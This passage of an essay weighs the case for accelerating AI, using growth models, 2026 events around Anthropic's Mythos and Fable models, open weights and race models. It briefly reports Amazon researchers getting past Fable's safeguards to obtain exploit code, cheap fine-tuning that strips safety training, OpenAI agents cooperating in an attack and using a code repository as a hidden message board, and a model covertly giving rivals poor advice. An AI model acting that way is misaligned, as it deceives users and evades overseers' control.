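Shortly afterwards, at t = 0.83, the leader's value becomes infinite. No real quantity can do that, so the equation can at most describe growth until some limit slows it. But if dx/dt rises less than in proportion to x, as in dx/dt = √x, the follower catches up in relative terms. By t = 10, the leader is at about 37 and the follower at about 36.

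In all these cases the follower reaches each level a fixed time after the leader, 0.17 time units in the table. The gap in capability can therefore widen while the number of months behind stays constant. If capability doubles every nine months, a developer three months behind faces a rival 1.26 times as capable. If it doubles every three months, the rival is twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, eight times as capable.

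Which case applies to AI depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without extra people or computing power. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms changes the pace of further discoveries both directly and by making AI systems better at research. If the two effects together raise the pace by more than 1 per cent, progress accelerates. This total works like the exponent in the equations above, which was 2 in the table and ½ in the case where the follower catches up. In older industries such as farming and semiconductors, where only the direct effect operates, the total is well below 1.

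For AI, they calculate that the condition holds if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, makes AI researchers at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, and rising. By that estimate, AI was moving towards the runaway case in September 2026 but had not reached it. They stress that the data are poor, and that shortages of human judgement, training data or computing power for experiments could weaken the loop.

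A gap could still open below the threshold, because developers don't have equal resources. If dx/dt = R√x, where x is capability and R is chips and staff, a head start fades, but a developer with twice the resources eventually becomes about four times as capable. A shortage of computing power for experiments would favour whoever owns the most chips.

A leader can also keep the benefits of AI research to itself. The release notes for Anthropic's Fable 5 model, quoted by the technology analyst Evans (2026), disclosed new measures to limit the model's usefulness for building frontier language models. Users would not see when these applied, so a rival might get poor advice without knowing it. This supports Verdon's worry about concentration more than it supports his market theory. Buterin's worst case also doesn't depend on progress following a smooth curve. A developer that made one sudden discovery,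 such as a method that multiplied its computing power a hundredfold, could use it to find the next ones before anybody else.

### The field in 2026

By the middle of 2026, no developer had a commanding lead. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had shocked cybersecurity experts. But less than three weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, which the White House also considered capable enough to need a limited release. Verdon told Hsu that Musk's xAI still had to catch up on algorithms, but he expected it to do so with enough computing power. Two closely matched developers and a very rich rival behind them look more like Sutton's industry than like a monopoly or a wide-open market.

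Open-weight models are slightly further behind. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had the informed impression that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could stand "toe-to-toe" with the best closed models. Within days DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had released a newer model. The strength of Chinese open models is awkward for accelerationists who want both open models and American dominance.

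Such comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, as Gold recalls, so for a time the public could not use the most capable system. Public rankings can therefore understate the gap Verdon fears, between what the leader has and what everyone else has.

### Do many developers mean many kinds of AI?

Verdon wants many developers both to check each other's power and to try different things. Liwei Jiang and colleagues tested something close to the second point in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. Across a wider set of open-ended questions, answers from different models were on average 71 to 82 per cent similar, on a measure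 that compares the meaning of texts. The most similar pairs included models from rival companies and countries. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81 per cent.

The models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or a design made more similar errors, but the more accurate models tended to err together even when they shared neither. Both studies used models that are now old, and similar prose doesn't prove that two systems would behave alike in everything. Still, the pattern for accurate models suggests that progress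 alone won't restore variety, and the likely causes, such as training on much the same text and on each other's outputs, remain.

Research on algorithmic monoculture shows why this matters even to people who never compare models. Suppose five employers each use their own screening method, and each method wrongly rejects one good applicant in five. If the errors are independent, all five employers reject about one good applicant in 3,000. If they all buy the same tool, which wrongly rejects only one in ten, then one good applicant in ten is rejected everywhere. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers can also suffer. A group of firms can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own methods.

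Similar models could still check each other's power, just as two armies with identical rifles can deter each other. But relying on similar models would be a poor way to explore different approaches, and a trick that worked on one would be more likely to work on the rest.

### The case for and against open weights

Open weights are Verdon's main remedy, and their strongest advantage is that nobody can take them back. A company that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't depend on the developer's prices, rules or survival, as it would with a closed model. Outside researchers can study how the model works without asking permission. Because any cloud company can run the model, no seller can charge much more than the cost of running it.

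Publishing a model's weights spreads the ability to use it more than the ability to make the next one. Somebody still has to pay for training, and the firms that now publish weights can stop when it no longer suits them. The largest models are also hard to run. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a 2026 commentary, argues that fears of an open model at the level of Mythos are overdone, because an attacker would also need good software around the model and the computing power to run it. It estimates that the leading models have roughly 3 to 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, 4 trillion parameters fill 4 terabytes of memory, or about 14 top-end AI chips with 288 gigabytes each. Needing that much hardware would stop a teenager, but would do little to stop a government or an organised criminal group, which could rent the chips. It would also stop most of the ordinary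 people whom Verdon wants to empower.

The case against open weights starts from the same fact, that nobody can take them back. Safeguards can also be removed after release. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Simon Lermen and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 on further training of a model whose weights Meta had published, and cut its refusal rate for harmful requests to about 1 per cent. A guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026) was fairly relaxed about hacking. He expected more attacks but manageable damage, and thought defenders might win in the long run. He thought biology was different, because factories can't make vaccines and drugs at the speed of software, and a highly capable biological model, once published, "is just not a thing you can claw back".

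*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a sensible test of how much an open release adds to the harm people could already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. Most models probably add little, and the benefits of releasing them are large. When open models trail closed ones by a few months, defenders can use the closed model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get an open one as good, but a few months are of little use against a new pathogen. That favours free release for most models and a serious test of biological ability before the strongest ones are published, which is a narrower policy than either camp usually asks for.

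### The order against Mythos and Fable

The dispute Verdon cites as proof that concentration backfires began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, at home or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would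 halt nearly all new releases.

The cause was a report from Amazon, which is both a large investor in Anthropic and a rival developer. Its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but its account is specific enough for others to check.

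The order's legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The letter also relied on rules about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to justify a licence requirement for foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

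The government retreated within three weeks, letting Anthropic restore Mythos to selected American organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on how it releases these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but turns away more harmless coding requests than before.

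Verdon told Hsu, while the ban was still in force, that the "over-centralization of AI power backfired" on Anthropic, and that if OpenAI and xAI had also had models of the Mythos class, "we wouldn't be having this conversation". According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), less than two weeks after the order the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, the first time it had asked an American company to hold back a model before launch. OpenAI complied, and planned a general release within weeks. Once a second developer had a powerful model, the government tried to control access to that model too, rather than dropping the idea as Verdon's comment implied it would.

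Verdon also said that Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by concentrating on cybersecurity. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a similar charge from the company's critics. It also cites a Financial Times count, which found that about 5 in every 1,000 words Anthropic published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI. Since OpenAI also faced limits, heavy warnings can't be the whole explanation. They might help explain why Anthropic got an order while OpenAI got a request, which OpenAI described as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). But the cases also differed in that Fable was already in public use when the government received Amazon's report.

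Verdon is right that a closed model has a single point of failure. He warns that whoever controls the central node of a system controls all of it, and a single letter to Anthropic cut off a product that the company says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But the government exercised that control, and it could have done the same to five closed American developers with five letters. The settlement also brought the state and a leading laboratory closer together, since Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models, staff to work beside them and computing power for their tests. This is the kind of merger between the state and AI companies that Verdon told Hsu he opposes, although he likes the administration's AI policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the objection one might have expected from Verdon. He didn't mind extensive safety testing, but he disliked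 "the government picking the customers".

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the order could not have taken the model away from anyone who had already downloaded it. Anthropic could not have added the new filter to those copies, and no one could have withdrawn them if Amazon had found something worse.

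## Are the gains from faster growth worth the risk?

The third premise of the accelerationist case is that faster progress would bring people wealth and longer lives sooner, so any delay deprives them of some of these gains. Few economists doubt that technology has made people richer and longer-lived in the past. They disagree about how much AI would add, who would benefit, and how much risk of disaster the gains would justify.

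### Why lasting growth comes from ideas

Economists largely share Andreessen's view that technology is the only lasting source of growth. Robert Solow showed in 1956 that a country can't keep getting richer just by adding machines, because each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before. Paul Romer explained in 1990 why this limit doesn't apply to ideas. Only one person at a time can drive a tractor, but any number of farmers can use the same method of rotating crops. Doubling a country's workers and machines therefore leaves output per person about the same, while a better method raises everyone's output.

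Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, added in 1995 that new ideas tend to get harder to find. In his model:

growth rate of technology = L^λ / A^β

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas, and λ and β are positive constants. As A rises, the same number of researchers produces slower growth, so steady growth requires more and more researchers. If λ is 1 and β is 3, for example, growth of 2 per cent a year requires the research workforce to grow by 6 per cent a year.

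American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, Jones notes in the 2026 essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Andreessen lists population and technology as separate sources of growth, but in this model technology depends on population. If the number of people falls, the number of researchers eventually falls too, and growth fades. This strengthens Andreessen's case for AI, since machines that do research would remove the limit. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones calculated that growth of 10 per cent a year would require the number of researchers to rise at least five times as fast as before.

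### The 2 per cent that innovators keep

Andreessen's *Manifesto* calls innovation in a market system "inherently philanthropic" because innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. The figure comes from William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), which compared productivity gains in American non-farm businesses between 1948 and 2001 with their profits above a normal return on capital. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7 per cent of the gain at first and lost about a fifth of that share each year to imitation, which left them with 2.2 per cent over the life of an innovation. Buyers got most of the rest through lower prices.

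The estimate supports Andreessen on one point. A company that keeps so little of the value it creates will pass up many projects that would have benefited everybody, so rules that discourage innovation can cost the public far more than they cost the company.

But Nordhaus measured how buyers and sellers divide the benefits of what they trade, and he left out harm to third parties. Leaded petrol made engines more efficient, which counts as a gain in the productivity statistics, but it also poisoned children who never bought any. Even if developers keep only 2 per cent of the benefits, the damage could still exceed the benefits. If a model does $100 of good and $150 of damage to outsiders, a developer that keeps $2 and pays for none of the damage will still release it.

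Nordhaus's figure is also an average over half a century of very different products. An AI developer with few rivals might keep more.

### What a year's delay costs

Rough figures for people now alive are enough to test Andreessen's charge that slowing AI is murder. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent all those deaths, and that a year's delay pushes every cure back by a year. The delay would then lead to 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). If safety researchers used the year to cut the chance from 5 per cent to 4, the delay would save 80 million lives on average and lose 60 million.

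The break-even point falls in proportion to the share of deaths that AI would prevent:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 points |
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.0075 points |

The first row assumes that AI cures aging as well as disease, and that everyone gets the treatment. Nearly 5 million children under five die each year, mostly from causes doctors already know how to prevent or treat, because their families lack money, clean water or a clinic. Effective combinations of HIV drugs arrived in 1996, but a decade later most Africans who needed them still couldn't get them.

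Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the figure again, unless AI stops ageing, because most people who die in a given year are old. If AI would have given each of them ten more years, and extinction would take about 40 years from the average living person, the break-even cut in extinction risk is 0.19 percentage points, even when AI prevents every death.

Whether a year's delay can reduce the risk by that much depends on how large the risk is to begin with. If it is 10 per cent, safety researchers need to remove about a thirteenth of it to justify the loss of 60 million lives. If it is 0.5 per cent, even removing all of it wouldn't be enough. By this arithmetic, someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone and very likely to cure ageing is right to object to delay. Andreessen could hold both beliefs. But his charge of murder would also apply to a developer that added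 one percentage point to the chance of extinction, since that would cause 80 million deaths on average.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that utilitarians who count future people should put safety far ahead of speed. He estimated that the galaxies around our own could support about 10²³ human beings, so every second of delay in settling them forgoes about 100 trillion lives, a figure accelerationists could use to support their case. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes roughly a billionth of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

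On that view, the break-even cut for a year's delay is about a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Many people will not accept that someone who might never exist matters as much as someone who does, and Bostrom himself noted that a utilitarian who counted only existing people would have more reason to hurry. But much weaker assumptions still change the result a lot. Giving equal weight to just ten future people for each person now alive makes the break-even cut about 0.07 percentage points, even if AI would prevent every death.

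### Bostrom's case for haste

More than twenty years later, Bostrom did the sums for existing people only. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Without it, the average person alive has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now rather than never lengthens the average life when:

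(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure depends on valuing a year of life in the 32nd century the same as next year. Bostrom also tries discounting future years by 3 per cent a year. Applying the same discount here, with a constant yearly risk of death in each case, makes 1,400 years worth about 33 of today's and 40 years about 18, so the limit falls to about 44 per cent. That is still a very large gamble, and few safety advocates offer a choice of "now or never" in any case, since most want a delay.

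Bostrom therefore asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. His answer is to launch once another year of research would save fewer lives than would be lost to ordinary deaths in that year. In most of his cases the best delay is less than ten years. It is shortest when safety research goes very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

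His delays are this short partly because he simplifies how people die. He assumes that a constant 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which gives everyone 40 more years on average. The real figure is 0.75 per cent and climbs only as today's population ages. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year. Without discounting, the best time to launch is after about nine and a half years at his death rate, when the risk is 19 per cent, and after about 21 years at the real rate, when it is 6 per cent. The ageing of the population would shorten the second delay somewhat, but the model exaggerates how many people would die in the first few years of waiting.

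His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry to build superintelligence and then pause, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it widely. He thinks safety researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. This supports accelerationists until the system is built, but then somebody has to be able to stop. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He also accepts that if medicine were about to slow ageing by 90 per cent without superintelligence, waiting 50 years might be best.

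Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, discusses Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in *full speed ahead* and calls its accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. When Bostrom posted the paper on a forum, he stressed that it leaves out the perspective of minimising existential risk, which he had meant to include.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

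The arithmetic so far counts lives and ignores money, which is the main subject of Andreessen's argument about growth. Jones put the two together in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024. He gives a person who consumes c each year this much well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds much less than the last, and well-being never rises above ū, however rich people become.

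Next he needs the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, which he calls v(c). For the average American it is about 6, because officials' estimates imply that a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Now suppose that running a powerful AI makes consumption grow by g a year and carries a chance δ of extinction each year. Another year of AI is worth having as long as:

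δ × v(c) < g

The left side is the value of the life put at risk and the right side is the extra consumption. People value their lives more as they grow richer, so the left side rises, and at some point they should stop. Jones tried g = 10 per cent and δ = 1 per cent, both chosen for illustration, which means stopping when v(c) reaches 10:

| γ | Years of AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
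| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If δ is 2 per cent instead, using the AI is worthwhile only while v(c) is below 5. Since v(c) is already 6, people should never switch the AI on, whichever row describes them.

Economists usually study values of γ at or above 1, and Jones finds the results for 1 and below unappealing. In slides for a later talk, Jones (2025) suggested that entrepreneurs may not be very averse to risk. That might explain some of the enthusiasm in Silicon Valley, although people there may also believe the risk is small.

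In a second model the risk comes all at once, when people first adopt AI, and Jones asks what is the largest risk worth taking. He also lets AI halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200:

| γ | Growth of 10% | Infinite wealth at once | Growth of 10%, death rate halved | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
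| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

In the second column, where γ is 2, even infinite wealth does not justify a 10 per cent risk. Well-being has an upper limit, ū, of 7 units, and the average American already has 6. Infinite wealth would add only one more, and ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would provide about half of that gain anyway. The rest justifies a risk of only about 7 per cent.

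This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year on top of a 1 per cent chance of dying. Halving the chance of dying lowers the total from 2 per cent to 1.5, which makes the future worth a third more and alone justifies a risk of 25 per cent. With a much lower discount rate and γ at 2, the largest acceptable risk falls to 3 per cent for infinite wealth alone, but rises to 91 per cent if the death rate also halves. The second figure is so high partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives also make the population grow faster for ever. In a variant with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

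Accelerationists who want to use these results should therefore talk about medicine and say little about wealth. Even then, the results apply only if safer AI systems could not find the same cures. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while the risk falls, though he says it may be the best one. Tom Houlden added this option in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* and, after correcting an error in his code in 2025, found that pausing is best in some cases. Jones also counts a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, although he recognises that many people would consider it much worse.

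### What to spend on safety

A society can also keep building AI and pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed around 0.3 per cent of those at risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's GDP per head.

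How much of that to spend depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In his main case, AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1 per cent within ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the risk starts at 0.5 per cent, the best policy is to spend 8.3 per cent. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the 15.8 per cent to 29.5 per cent.

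Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, which in the United States would be well over $2 trillion a year. In about a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, so the average depends on guesses. It is also hard to see how safety laboratories could use $2 trillion a year. But a society could pay for AI safety by accepting slower growth, just as most of the cost of Covid came from lost output. In two-thirds of the runs, it was worth giving up at least 1 per cent of GDP a year. Accelerationists who accept the usual value of a life have to explain why that is too much. Their best argument would be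 evidence that the risk is far below 1 per cent.

### Can faster growth make the world safer?

Another argument for speed applies even if technology is dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) treat the yearly chance of catastrophe as depending on the level of technology. If civilisation has to pass through a dangerous stretch to reach a safer one, passing through faster lowers the total risk. Suppose the stretch carries a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent. The chance of surviving it is about 61 per cent if crossing takes 100 years, and about 78 per cent at twice the speed. A society that stopped halfway would face the same 0.5 per cent risk every year and would almost certainly perish eventually.

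Their second reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. They compare this to a Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets's proposal that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. Suppose that doubling a society's technology doubles the yearly risk, and that the risk is also proportional to the square of the share of potential consumption the society keeps. The society can cancel the extra risk by giving up 29 per cent of its potential consumption and still end up 41 per cent richer than before. In a newer version, whose abstract the blog Marginal Revolution posted in December 2025, they write that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

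The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the dangerous period will ever end. According to a forum summary of his work, he objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model treated consumption as the source of the danger, when the worst risks plausibly come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model, in which technology raises the risk directly, meets this objection. If the danger doesn't end, the future is much shorter than Bostrom supposed in 2003. At a steady risk of 10 per cent a century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average.

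Accelerationists cannot simply apply the argument to AI, because it is about speeding up all technology evenly. If AI speeds up while the means of controlling it improve only with the passage of time, faster progress can raise the total risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it makes catastrophe certain. The result also changes when the danger comes from inventing a technology. If each invention carries a fixed risk, speed doesn't change the total, but if haste makes a first attempt more likely to go wrong, speed increases it. The risk of losing control of a new AI system seems closer to this kind than to the risk that builds up over a century of living with nuclear weapons.

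The second reason also depends on someone responding to people's growing desire for safety by banning dangerous methods or paying for protective measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who does this. Verdon and Andreessen oppose most of the rules such a planner would make, so they could use only the first reason.

### Would the gains be that large?

Jones generously assumed that AI would bring 10 per cent growth. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an essay from October 2025, that growth is limited by the difficulty of making things in the physical world, not by a lack of intelligence. People today already have more combined brainpower than at any time in history, he says. A machine might design a better mousetrap, but somebody still has to build it, and materials are limited. He does expect large productivity gains from some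 uses, such as robotaxis.

Jones makes a related point about "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had to work with in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. If AI instantly does eight hours of a ten-hour job, the job gets only five times faster, however capable the AI becomes. Fukuyama's argument is weaker if robots can also do the remaining two hours, because the limits are then energy and materials, which machines can help find.

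Cunningham and colleagues note that rules and political resistance could also substantially delay the use of AI research results, even if the research began to speed itself up. They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. An AI might become very good at improving AI, or at least at improving its scores on tests of AI research, without getting much better at nursing or building houses.

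The same work also contains the main counterargument. In Jones's 1995 model, the number of researchers limits growth, and AI systems that do research are extra researchers that developers can copy. Cunningham and his co-authors judged this feedback too weak, so far, to sustain itself.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, think rapid growth is possible and fear it. They are ecological economists, who study the economy as part of the natural world. They argue that economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, and that efficiency doesn't solve the problem because people respond to cheaper production by producing more. They would cap resource use and aim for enough for everyone instead of endless growth. They also argue that more income adds little to well-being once people have met their needs.

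The evidence for that last claim is mixed. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found in 2023 that happiness kept rising with income for most Americans they studied, though each further gain took a larger increase in income. That is close to Jones's case where γ is 1, which is the most favourable to taking risks. On the environment, Britain has roughly halved its domestic carbon dioxide emissions since 1990 while its economy grew by well over half, so the link between growth and emissions can weaken. Global emissions have kept rising, however.

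Doubts about the size of the gains don't go far toward settling the argument because, as Jones points out, AI is most likely to be able to destroy us in the same future in which it transforms the economy. If Fukuyama is right, we have less to gain from hurrying, but the risk is probably smaller too.

### Who receives the gains?

Nordhaus found that most of the value of innovation went to buyers. Most buyers are also workers, and they benefit from lower prices only if they still have an income. O'Neill and his colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that rich people will use AI to replace workers, making a few people much richer and most people poorer. Many economists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as happened after earlier inventions, but that is less certain if machines can do the new jobs too.

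The trade-off depends heavily on how the gains are distributed, which averages hide. When γ is 2, doubling an average American's consumption adds 0.5 units of well-being, while doubling that of someone ten times richer adds 0.05. A given rise in GDP is therefore worth far less if it goes to people who are already rich.

Jones's first model also implies that people should disagree about how much risk to take. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, an American with half the average consumption would want to run the AI for more than 11 years, accepting a total risk of about 11 per cent. An American with twice the average would not switch it on at all. Bostrom similarly expects the old, the sick and the poor to want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. In practice, wealthy founders and investors make the decision, and by this reasoning they should be among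 the most cautious.

The poorer person's willingness to take the risk depends on sharing in the growth. If AI raises average consumption but not theirs, they face the danger without any financial gain, though they might still get better medicine. O'Neill and his colleagues suggest a wealth tax and a universal basic income to spread the gains. Andreessen rejects a basic income, which he says would turn people into "zoo animals", and expects AI to raise wages instead.

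## Does competition between AI developers make AI safer or more dangerous?

Competition between developers may change how risky AI is, and so whether its gains justify the risk. Most safety advocates think competition makes AI more dangerous, because a company in a race has less time for testing. Accelerationists think that customers and rivals hold developers accountable, and that having many AIs is safer than having one.

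### The case for rivalry

A bank won't keep using an AI agent that invents figures, and it can easily switch to another developer's model. Developers who want its business have to make their agents reliable, which takes some of the same work as making them safe. A reader similarly wrote in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that AI systems may have to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world.

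Rivals also look for each other's faults. Amazon, for example, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Without rivals, its developer might have learned of the weakness from an attacker.

Verdon fears both a singleton and a war between singletons, and cares most about balance. If one of ten equally strong AI systems turns on people, it faces the other nine, whereas if only two exist, either could win.

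This works only if the other systems take people's side. OpenAI's agents worked together in the Hugging Face attack, and IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists another case, in which OpenAI's models used an internal software repository as a message board while they searched for missing files. Systems from competing companies might be less inclined to cooperate. But a balance of power doesn't guarantee peace, since the great powers of Europe were fairly evenly matched when they went to war in 1914.

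Customers can punish a developer only for harm that they notice and care about. After two of de Havilland's Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators published the cause, and Boeing and Douglas went on to take most of the market for jets. Competition rewarded safety in that case because the careless company lost business to its rivals. But an AI that escaped control altogether would also hurt careful developers and their customers, and a developer that didn't survive the disaster couldn't win business from it.

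Competition can fail to prevent harm, even to users. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of recommendation algorithms, which spread addictive content even though the companies behind them compete hard for users.

### A race that everyone can lose

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which one team's mistake hurts everybody. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

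A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the team's enmity towards its rivals. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than risk-taking.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ points, however many rivals it has. The cut also adds a point of disaster risk, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

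s = µ / (e × n)

With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by being reckless. When µ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

Information about rivals generally makes things worse. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can take precautions only as far as its lead over the second team allows, and leads shrink as teams multiply. When µ is 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. These are the risks of disaster when e is 1:

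| What the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Accelerationists can point to the second row, where extra teams lower the risk if skill matters a lot. In that case, a team takes risks only when it knows it is weak, and a weak team rarely beats four others. But AI developers release models every few weeks and outsiders rank them, so the real race looks more like the bottom row.

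Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case. When µ is 1 and no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, halving enmity (e) cuts the risk from 50 per cent to zero for two teams, and from 80 to 60 per cent for five.

The model leaves out the accelerationists' main point, that reliable products sell better. It also assumes a single finishing line, with no earlier accidents to learn from. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the race as a real danger but concludes that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can change the outcome.

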